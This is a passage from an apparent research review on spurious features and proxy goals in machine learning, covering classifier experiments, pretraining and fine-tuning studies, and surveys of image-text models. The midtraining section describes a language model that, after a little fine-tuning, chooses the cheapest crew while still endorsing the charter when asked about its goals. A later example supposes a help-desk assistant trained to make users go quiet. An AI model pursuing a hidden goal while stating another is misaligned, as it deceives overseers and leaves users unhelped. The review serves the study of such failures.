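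A standard classifier may never learn the bird's shape that well. Once it uses the background to correctly label a picture of a waterbird over water, that picture adds almost no further loss. The generative classifier still has to predict the bird in the picture, so it learns about shapes from common examples as well as rare ones. Li and colleagues measured how strong the training signal was on the toxic comments. In the standard classifier, the signal soon vanished for common examples and eventually faded for rare ones, while in the generative classifier it persisted for both.

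Differences in architecture or number of parameters do not explain the improvement. With both held the same, generative training on the comments reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.4 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent for standard training. Training a standard classifier to predict the text as well as the label, without telling it the label first, gave 35.4 per cent. It therefore seems to matter that the model learns how the text depends on the label, not merely that it learns about text. Generative training also lowered overall accuracy in this comparison from 91.4 to 79.8 per cent.

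The generative approach favours features that consistently agree with the label, which need not be the intended ones. In a simulation where Li and colleagues made the intended feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than the standard one on both common and rare examples. The approach also still needs some training examples in which the background doesn't match the label. If no waterbird in training had appeared over land, the background could outweigh the bird's shape.

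### Adding rows to a table

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, increased the training set from 10,000 rows to about 10 million in eight prediction tasks based on tables of records. The earlier experiments kept the data fixed or reduced them. In one of the eight tasks, the model predicts whether a flight will leave late. The researchers trained it on flights from 2016 to 2022 and tested it mainly on flights from 2024. For comparison, they also tested it on held-out flights from the training years.

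For each training size, the researchers tried many settings, such as the learning rate and network size, and used a separate validation set to choose among them and decide when to stop training. In one version, the validation rows came from the same source as the training rows, and in the other, they came from conditions closer to the main test, such as flights in 2023.

The choice of validation set usually made little difference at small training sizes, but from about a million rows upwards it could determine whether more data helped. With same-source validation, simple neural networks kept improving on the training source while getting worse on the shifted test, most clearly for flight delays, weather and cooking times. With shifted validation, more training rows generally improved the shifted results or left them stable. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, was less sensitive to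 this choice, and with same-source validation it mostly showed smaller gains or a mild decline.

The validation set of about 100,000 rows from 2023 was used only to choose among the trained networks and was not added to the 10 million training rows. This modest amount of a new kind of data changed the outcome, which far more data of the old kind had made worse.

Rubachev and colleagues also trained 95,700 networks to study how the best size changes with the amount of data. Larger networks did better on data from the training source, and their advantage grew with the number of rows. On the shifted tests, going beyond about 100,000 parameters brought little consistent benefit. As rows are added, validation on data from the training source therefore increasingly favors larger networks, even though their extra capacity helps little after the shift.

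A further test used TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that reads the training rows as part of its input instead of adjusting its parameters to them. The training rows were flights from March to December 2020, plus up to 40,000 flights from 2023. The newer flights improved the model's predictions for 2024, but adding more flights from 2020 eventually made them worse, possibly because each addition reduced the share of representative rows, although their number stayed the same.

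These tasks are less informative about proxies than the bird and face tasks, because nobody identified a spurious feature that the models relied on, and the true causes of flight delays may have changed after 2020. The study shows that more data from the same distribution can make a model worse on other distributions, but not that a spurious feature was responsible.

### When extra exceptions go to waste

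When a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the label, a larger sample from the same source adds exceptions that count against the proxy, but it can also add exceptions to the intended rule. In the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, ten times as many examples would leave about 3,000 exceptions to the spurious rule and 4,800 to the intended one, so the spurious rule would still need less memorization. The description-length calculation had a crossover point because its intended rule made no errors. Here both rules make errors at a fixed rate, so more data alone never changes which rule needs less memorization, as long as the classifier has room to memorize.

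More of the same data can help once a model no longer has room to memorize the exceptions. In one of the simulations by Li and colleagues, where the intended feature was reliable, a standard linear classifier with 1,026 inputs relied heavily on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples. With that many examples, it probably could no longer memorize every exception. The maze agents had even less opportunity to memorize exceptions because every update used new levels, and longer training at α = 0.001 gradually corrected them. Large generative models also usually train on their data only a few times, as Li and colleagues note, so results from networks trained a hundred times on a small dataset may not carry over to them.

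Varying one factor at a time allows causal conclusions. Sagawa and colleagues changed only the size of their classifiers, so size must have caused the decline under upweighting, whereas released image-text models differ in both size and training data. But greater size caused no such decline under plain training, and it helped when the dataset was balanced. Such an experiment therefore measures the effect of extra parameters under one training method and one mix of data, and changing either can reverse that effect.

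Every dataset with a known spurious feature contained some exceptions, and the remedies depended on them. If CelebA had included no images of blond men, researchers could not have upweighted them, selected a balanced subset, or discovered the problem from mistakes on held-out images.

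## Experiments that vary pretraining before ambiguous fine-tuning

When no fine-tuning example separates two rules, the choice between them depends on the network's inductive bias, which pretraining can change. Marty and colleagues conjectured that pretraining changes this bias by making complex rules easier to learn. To look for such an effect, researchers fine-tune networks with different pretraining on the same labelled examples, which two rules explain equally well. They then test the networks on examples where the rules disagree. Because the fine-tuning data were the same, a consistent difference in which rule the networks follow must come from differences that existed before fine-tuning.

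### One set of labels, two rules

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this design to test whether networks prefer rules about grammar or rules about the surface of a sentence. In one task, the label is 1 for "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" and 0 for "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase."

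The grammatical rule is that the label is 1 if the main verb is in the "-ing" form. A network can't follow this rule just by looking for "-ing", because "destroying" in the second sentence has that ending but isn't the main verb. The surface rule is that the label is 1 if the sentence contains the word "the". Both rules give the right label for every sentence in the training set, so α is zero.

The test includes sentences such as "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children." The main verb of this sentence is "impressing", but the sentence doesn't contain "the", so the grammatical rule gives 1 and the surface rule gives 0. The test sentences also have a different structure from the training sentences, so a network can't succeed by recognizing a template.

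Warstadt and colleagues give each network a bias score, which is the correlation between its answers and those of the grammatical rule. The score is 1 for a network that always follows the grammatical rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one that favours neither. A network that follows the grammatical rule on 75 per cent of test sentences scores 0.5 if its errors are spread evenly over the two labels.

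They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalization, to make 20 ambiguous tasks. They then pretrained 12 networks from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth network was RoBERTa, a public language model similar to BERT, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

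### Detecting a feature is easier than preferring it

A network might follow the surface rule because it cannot recognize the main verb. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each network on control tasks in which only one feature predicted the label. Most networks, including most of those with little pretraining, did almost perfectly. The exceptions involved two grammatical features, which networks pretrained on less than 100 million words learned poorly. The main analysis left out cases where a network had failed the relevant control.

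Langosco and colleagues noted that in classifiers, a lack of ability is hard to tell from a misdirected goal. The control tasks address this problem by showing that these networks could use the grammatical feature. On the ambiguous tasks, however, all 12 networks pretrained from scratch clearly preferred surface rules overall. Only RoBERTa followed the grammatical rule with some regularity, and even it often chose the surface rule. The networks therefore needed far more text to prefer grammatical features than to detect them.

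Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with distinguishing examples that had the grammatical label. With 10,000 training sentences, this meant 10, 30 or 100 examples. Networks with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words of pretraining text | Distinguishing examples at which the grammatical rule began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 100 |
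| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa) | Change already under way with none |

Within these overall patterns, the preference depended heavily on which two features were competing. Most of the networks preferred grammatical rules to sentence length even without distinguishing examples, but they strongly preferred capitalization to grammar. In a task that set capitalization against irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa needed 10 distinguishing examples to follow the grammatical rule reliably, while the networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. Sentence length and capitalization both seem simple to a person, so a designer could not easily have guessed which would be the stronger proxy.

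The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the amount of text, because network size also varied between the pretraining sets, and RoBERTa's text included news and web pages that the other networks weren't trained on. Either difference could partly explain the improvement between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Still, pretraining of some kind changed which rule the networks learned from data that fit either one.

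### When the counterexamples disappear

Ordinary datasets usually contain a few exceptions to a spurious rule. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied how pretrained networks use these exceptions. They fine-tuned networks on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In this dataset, the second sentence usually follows if all its words appear in the first.

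They tested this shortcut on HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs for which it fails. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", although the second sentence contains every word of the first. In a second experiment, the network had to classify pairs of questions as paraphrases or not. The challenge set for this task, PAWS, contains pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

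| Network | Parameters | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random start | 110 million | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 110 million | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 340 million | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | As BERT base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | As BERT large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

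On HANS, ten times as much pretraining text raised accuracy by 11.6 points for the smaller network and 5.7 for the larger one. Tripling the number of parameters raised accuracy by 8.9 points with the smaller amount of text and 3.0 with the larger. On PAWS, neither change made much difference, and most of the pretrained networks did worse than the one without pretraining.

The gains on HANS depended on a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. Among the 393,000 training pairs in MultiNLI, Tu and colleagues found 727 in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first but the second did not follow from it, a distinguishing share of less than 0.2 per cent. They took all the pairs in which the second sentence did not follow, ranked them by how many words the two sentences shared, and removed those with the most overlap first. After they had removed 6.4 per cent of the training data, most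 of the pretrained networks scored close to chance on HANS, like the network without pretraining. Removing as many pairs at random had no such effect.

That removal covered about 25,000 pairs. Only 727 of them were perfect counterexamples, but many others would have weakened the shortcut without contradicting it outright. The experiment shows that pretraining could not replace evidence against the shortcut, but it doesn't show that the 727 pairs alone produced the whole gain.

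Pretrained networks also took longer to learn from the exceptions than from the rest of the data. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levelled off would have left the model relying more on the shortcut. The pretrained language models learned something from the exceptions that carried over to new sentences, whereas the image models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments mostly memorized their exceptions.

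The number of exceptions needed depends on how hard the intended rule is to learn. The paraphrase dataset's 364,000 pairs included 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, but these hardly helped. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned networks directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but rose slowly to around 90 per cent on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complicated.

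### Why pretraining sometimes suffices and sometimes does not

In the grammar tasks, RoBERTa sometimes followed the intended rule without any counterexamples, but on HANS it did badly without them. This is probably because the intended rule in HANS is harder. Warstadt and colleagues point out that deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and they expect a model to need more pretraining to prefer such features than to prefer a verb form.

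Both results fit the description-length account, in which pretraining may give the intended rule a shorter description than the proxy or may only narrow the gap. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) suggests that pretraining could narrow the gap because a network that has learned to predict missing words can estimate a spurious word from its context, and this estimate is as easy to learn from as the word itself.

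Pretraining could also make a proxy easier to use. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues tested seven spurious features in models that answer questions about a passage in *Think Twice* (2023). For each feature, they split the test questions into two groups and measured the difference in the model's accuracy between them. More pretraining text and more parameters usually reduced this gap. For instance, it was an average of 1.2 points smaller for the larger RoBERTa than for the smaller one.

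One exception was a cue based on names. If a question begins with "who" and the passage mentions only one person, a model can answer by picking out the name without understanding the question. RoBERTa depended on this kind of cue more than BERT, which has the same architecture but had less pretraining. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more pretraining can make a model more likely to learn an easier version of the task. Answer length was another exception, but it affected most models about as much as it affected people, so the effect may simply reflect harder questions.

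The fine-tuning data also clearly affected how much a model relied on the features when the pretrained network stayed the same. The larger RoBERTa relied more on all seven features after fine-tuning on a trivia dataset than after fine-tuning on the original one. After fine-tuning on questions that people had written to fool a model, it relied less on every feature that affected models more than people.

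### The same design with current language models

These networks were small by current standards, and their pretraining differed in several ways at once. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by starting from the same pretrained model and varying only the midtraining, in which pretraining continues on selected documents before fine-tuning. The models had up to 110 billion parameters, and the two rules were more like goals than a rule about verbs is.

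In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Its goal could be to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew, or to follow a charter that gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions cost. One copy of each model was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, another on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and a control copy on unrelated text.

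All the copies were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In the test, the two goals required different crews, and the one required by the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average. The largest model followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases when its earlier training documents were about the charter, and maximized profit in 92 per cent when they were about profit. The fine-tuning examples fit both goals equally well, so the earlier documents determined which one the model pursued.

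This result supports the argument's claim that inductive bias determines which goal a model learns when several fit the training data equally well. It also shows that developers can influence that bias through text. It doesn't show that pretraining naturally favours the intended goal, because the same method instilled either goal, depending on the documents. Without documents about either goal, a 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter only 22 per cent of the time.

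The preference was easy to overturn. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with cases where the goals conflicted and the answer followed the opposite goal to the one in the documents. The model that had read about the charter then followed it in only 13 per cent of cases, and the model that had read about profit maximized profit in 46 per cent.

If the charter is the intended goal, the first change is worrying, because a few badly chosen examples nearly erased a preference that developers had instilled with 190 million tokens (words or parts of words). The second is more encouraging, since a few correct examples removed about half of an unwanted preference. The maze agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which started from random parameters, kept their proxy goal through thousands of levels that distinguished it from the intended one. The tasks are too different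 for an exact comparison, but pretrained language models can evidently change their behaviour after far fewer examples.

Conflicting fine-tuning examples also weakened the preference. When 10 per cent favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous, most of the effect of the earlier documents disappeared in both directions.

After training on the 2 per cent of examples favouring profit, the model mostly chose the cheaper crew, but it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking it about its goals would therefore not have revealed the change.

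Several further results limit what midtraining can do:

- A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect at any amount of midtraining, whereas models with 12 billion or more did.
- Documents that worked through example decisions had a larger effect than general descriptions. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a mixture of both raised the rate of following the charter from 22 to 65 per cent, but descriptions alone raised it only to 37 per cent.
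- When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two in 53 per cent of cases after reading about them, compared with 19 per cent for the control copy.

The effect also depended on the method of fine-tuning. In a separate model, training on text about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning imitated example answers, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

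Baines and colleagues used public methods, which may be less effective than companies' own. They also trained most versions only once, and a single version may be unrepresentative. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that the same fine-tuning can generalize differently when it starts from different checkpoints of one pretraining run.

### Ties without a familiar answer

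Pretraining gives less guidance about arbitrary rules than about a dispatcher's goals, which are easy to describe in documents. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 200 small arithmetic problems. Each problem had two inputs, y − 2 and y + 2, and the answer y, so the model could get the answer by adding 2 to the first input or subtracting 2 from the second. Given the new inputs 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

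On such test problems, the model followed the first rule 65.3 per cent of the time and the second 34.7 per cent. The examples were perfectly ambiguous, and pretraining had produced only a moderate preference.

Gao and colleagues stated the intended rule in every training prompt, then removed the statement before testing to see what the model had learned. Accuracy on the second rule rose from 34.7 to 51.6 per cent when the prompts stated that the second input was the relevant one, but accuracy on the first rule fell from 65.3 to 54.2 per cent when they stated that the first was relevant. The model could already produce the right training answers without using the statement, so training did little to make the model rely on it.

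Gao and colleagues got much better results by changing the loss. Alongside the ordinary training, they rewarded the model for giving the correct answer after a statement of the intended rule and penalized it for giving that answer after a statement of the proxy rule. Accuracy then rose to between 96.3 and 100 per cent. This method favoured the intended rule over the proxy without new labelled examples, but the designers had to know and describe both rules.

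Model size has had no clear effect in the recent experiments that vary it alongside a spurious feature. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets. A spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in correct answers, affected either 10 or 90 per cent of the training data. Accuracy often fell at the higher level, but in some mathematics tasks it stayed the same or rose. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call this result inconclusive. All the models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from that of earlier training.

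### How reinforcement learning can enlarge an earlier preference

Reinforcement learning might be expected to leave a preference between two equally rewarded goals unchanged. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that in a simple case it doesn't. They consider a model that follows one of several fixed policies, choosing policy i with probability wᵢ. Training changes only these probabilities, through one adjustable number for each policy. If two policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, and r̄ is the model's current average reward, then

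rate of change of log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄).

As long as the model sometimes follows a worse policy, r̄ is below r*. If policy i starts out more likely than policy j, the right-hand side is positive and the ratio of their probabilities grows, because the model tries the more likely policy more often and so receives more reward for it.

Suppose the help-desk assistant starts out trying to fix the problem in 30 per cent of chats, trying to get the user to go quiet in 20 per cent, and doing something useless in the rest. If the first two strategies always earn the same reward, training makes both more common but favours fixing the problem. If the two starting percentages were swapped, training would favour getting the user to go quiet. A preference from pretraining can therefore grow during fine-tuning even though no fine-tuning example rewards one strategy more than the other.

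Real training also changes the policies, so the formula may not predict the outcome of training. In the dispatcher experiment, reinforcement learning with written reasoning slightly reduced the advantage from the charter documents. The formula would predict an increase if the model had initially favoured the charter.

Brown and Young also found that when their maze agents trained on two target objects in succession, and the objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order could considerably change which objects the agents preferred at the end. Knowing which goals an agent has trained on is therefore not enough to predict its preferences.

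### Pretrained models that pick the examples to label

Warstadt, Baines and their colleagues knew both rules and could write examples to distinguish them. Developers who don't know the proxy might instead use active learning, in which a model trains on a small labelled set and then selects further examples from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether active learning resolves ambiguity. Their example is a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, which could have learned either colour or shape. A label for a blue square would show which feature is intended. Their method selects the examples for which the model's most likely label has the lowest probability. A person labels these, the original model trains again on the enlarged set, and the process repeats.

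In a version of the Waterbirds task, 95 per cent of the birds in the training images appeared on their usual background. When the pretrained network chose which images to have labelled, it picked birds on an unusual background much more often than chance would, although nobody had told it that backgrounds mattered. With the same number of labels, its accuracy on a balanced test was 11 percentage points higher than with randomly selected images. For birds on an unusual background, the gain averaged 25 points. Active selection matched the final accuracy of random selection with one-fifth as many labels.

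The advantage was smaller on other data. Random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, 1.6 times as many to detect people in scenes with trees or buildings, and 1.3 times as many to predict product review ratings.

Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse than with random selection. Tamkin and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A simple linear classifier could separate the four combinations of bird and background far more easily in the pretrained network's internal representation than in that of a network without pretraining. A network must represent both features to become uncertain when they point to different labels.

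The amount of pretraining data seemed to matter more than the number of parameters. On the animal photographs, active selection worked better than random selection for a network pretrained on a larger image collection, but not for a network of the same size pretrained on a smaller one. Doubling the network's depth from about 50 to 101 layers, with the same pretraining data, made no visible difference.

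Other work supports the benefit but shows that it depends on the method. In *Plex* (2022), active selection needed about 30 per cent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy when the model had the largest and most varied pretraining, and about 20 per cent fewer with a smaller pretraining set. In *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), however, using a pretrained network in an older selection method worsened results for most numbers of labels on a standard image dataset. That experiment used the selected images to train a different network that started from random parameters, and images that are informative for one network may not be informative for another.

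Active selection can make examples that distinguish the rules much more common in the labelled data than in the pool, but it can't find examples that the pool doesn't contain. It also depends on the model being uncertain where the rules disagree. A help-desk assistant that was already confident that silence meant success would be unlikely to select chats in which customers had silently given up, even if the company had thousands of them on file.

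## Surveys of released image-text models: model size against training data

Image-text models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures and the text that appeared beside them. Developers have released many of these models, varying in size and training data, so researchers can compare much larger image models than those in the controlled experiments.

### How CLIP learns

The best-known image-text model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's embedding becomes more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions.

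To classify a new picture, a user writes a description of each category, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and the model picks the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples of the task. If the model treats snow as a sign of polar bears, it learned this from the web rather than from a small dataset made for the task.

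CLIP attracted attention because its accuracy fell unusually little on new kinds of test images. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way. CLIP models lose only about 6 points. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its use of language and its training method, so it was unclear which had made it robust.

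### Ruling out size, language and the loss function

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the possible causes. They needed a measure that a model couldn't improve simply by becoming more accurate in general, so they used *effective robustness*. They fitted a curve β to the results of ImageNet-trained models, which gives the accuracy to expect on a shifted test from a model's accuracy on ImageNet. Then

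effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

Suppose that models with 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet usually score 63 per cent on the shifted test. A model that scores 75 per cent on ImageNet and 69 per cent on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. Another model could do better on both tests and still have no effective robustness, if its score on the shifted test is the usual one for its ImageNet accuracy.

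Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies to rule out the number of images as an explanation for effective robustness. Those studies had trained models on random subsets of a dataset, which come from the same distribution as the whole. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More data from the same distribution improved accuracy on shifted tests, but only by as much as the improvement on the ordinary test would predict.

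To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

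Two further explanations failed. Varying the wording of the category descriptions in over a hundred ways produced no real gain in robustness. Fang and colleagues also found no real gain when they trained on ImageNet pictures alone, using other methods that, like CLIP's, teach a model to give matching pairs similar representations.

Changing the source of the images did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11 per cent whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 per cent for a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

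Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP owes its robustness to a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the training distribution matters than that its diversity does, because they neither measured diversity nor varied it separately. The shifted tests also included sketches and sculptures, which differ from photographs in much more than a single spurious feature.

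### Mixing sources can dilute robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether the diversity gained by combining datasets helps, using image-text pairs from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on 5 million to 15 million pairs from each source. No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and places.

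Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection of web images. On each shifted test, the resulting model's robustness fell between that of a model trained on 15 million Flickr pairs and that of a model trained on 15 million LAION pairs. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate robustness. When they varied the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

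They explain this with a simplified classifier. The training data contain a signal in some direction θ, mixed with noise, and the classifier estimates that direction. The ordinary and shifted tests have signals in directions θ₁ and θ₂, with signal-to-noise ratios ρ₁² and ρ₂². Let z₁ and z₂ be the classifier's accuracies on the two tests, converted to a scale on which 50 per cent is 0, 84 per cent is 1 and 98 per cent is 2. For large datasets,

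z₂/z₁ = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

This ratio does not depend on the number of training examples. If the ratio is 0.5 and the classifier is 84 per cent accurate on the ordinary test, it is 69 per cent accurate on the shifted one. Four times as many examples would double both z values and raise the accuracies to 98 and 84 per cent. The ratio would still be 0.5, because it depends on how closely the training source resembles each test. If the training signal pointed away from the shifted test's signal, the ratio would be negative, and more examples would reduce accuracy on the shifted test. Pooling two sources gives a ratio between those of the individual sources.

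The benefit of a new source depends on what it adds, just as extra CoinRun levels helped only when the coin was in a different place. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. Their datasets were small for image-text models, but they cite evidence that the same trends hold for models trained on 400 million pairs.

### The case for architecture and size

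Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, replied that other factors also matter, including architecture, parameter count and image resolution. On a task with 100 categories, they trained an ordinary classifier on 2.4 million images and found it about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million.

Two models trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet pictures differed in how well they recognised sketches. VGG-16, an older design, identified 25 per cent correctly, while VOLO, a recent one, identified 55 per cent. In controlled experiments, networks with more parameters were usually more robust, but on the smallest datasets extra parameters could make them less so.

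Part of the disagreement comes from how robustness is measured. Feuer and colleagues mainly used average accuracy on shifted tests, which, unlike effective robustness, rises when a model improves in general. However, they also report that some recent architectures depart from the curve Fang and colleagues relied on, even when the training data is held fixed. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that the training distribution is almost all that matters.

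Their results on data are closer to those of Fang and colleagues than they first appear. Average accuracy on the shifted tests rose from 42 to 70 per cent as the training set grew twentyfold, but the additional images came from new sources. A network trained on about 1.2 million images from several sources scored 65.5 per cent. One trained on ImageNet, which is about the same size, scored 50.5 per cent, although it did better on the ordinary test. Adding a larger ImageNet collection made the training set about ten times larger but raised accuracy on the shifted tests only to 53.8 per cent.

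### A survey of 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) report the largest survey to focus on spurious features in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public image-text models, which have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

Besides ImageNet, the researchers used two tests with known spurious features. One was the CelebA task of recognizing blond hair, where gender is the spurious feature. In the other, UrbanCars, a model classifies a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Each image combines a car with a city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model therefore has to ignore two misleading features to do well on the hardest images.

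Sarridis and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if sorting the models by size would also sort them by accuracy, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

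On UrbanCars, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and parameter count almost disappears, while the correlation with dataset size remains substantial. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Two models that scored 83.1 and 83.0 per cent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weakening correlation to the number of spurious features. However, the two datasets also differ in many other ways, since CelebA consists of portraits and UrbanCars of composite street and country scenes. Within UrbanCars alone, the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the second object matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation therefore seems to depend on which feature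 conflicts with the car as well as on how many do.

The researchers suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. They may be right, but the correlation stayed slightly positive even when both features were misleading. Larger models might also be recognizing cars better while relying on context about as much as before.

The result also depends somewhat on wording. When the researchers used 80 different templates for the category descriptions, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. They treat a correlation of 0.19 with image resolution as statistically significant, so the finding that size is irrelevant may not hold with different prompts.

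### Where the 4.2-point loss comes from

Larger models often have newer designs and more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models within 11 groups. The models in each group had the same design, training dataset, image resolution and patch size, but different numbers of parameters. Across 26 pairs, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

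Individual results varied widely around the average. The larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with one tie. In one group of models, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4 to 34.4 per cent at the middle size, then rose to 50.4 per cent at the largest. In another, it rose from 52.8 to 79.2 per cent, then fell to 58.4 per cent.

In the published scores, the loss is concentrated in two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which Google trained on its own dataset, WebLI. On average, the larger model lost about 15 points in the nine pairs from these families and gained about 1.5 points in the other 17 pairs. A larger model can therefore rely more on spurious features than a smaller one trained on the same data, but these comparisons give little reason to expect larger models to lose points in general.

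### What the data correlations measure

Larger datasets usually differ from smaller ones in content as well as size, so the correlation with dataset size need not conflict with the argument that more data from the same distribution cannot separate tied goals. WebLI, for example, has 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages and is likely to include scenes that are missing from a collection of 15 million English-captioned photographs.

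CommonPool, a series of unfiltered web collections, comes closer to varying size alone. These are the average results for models trained on each version:

| CommonPool examples | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

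Models trained on the smallest version of the dataset could barely recognize anything, so their poor results on UrbanCars reflect a lack of ability more than a preference for backgrounds. The last increase in data brought a large gain on ImageNet and none on UrbanCars, but it also brought a large gain on CelebA. The models trained on each version may differ in size and design, so even this comparison is imperfect.

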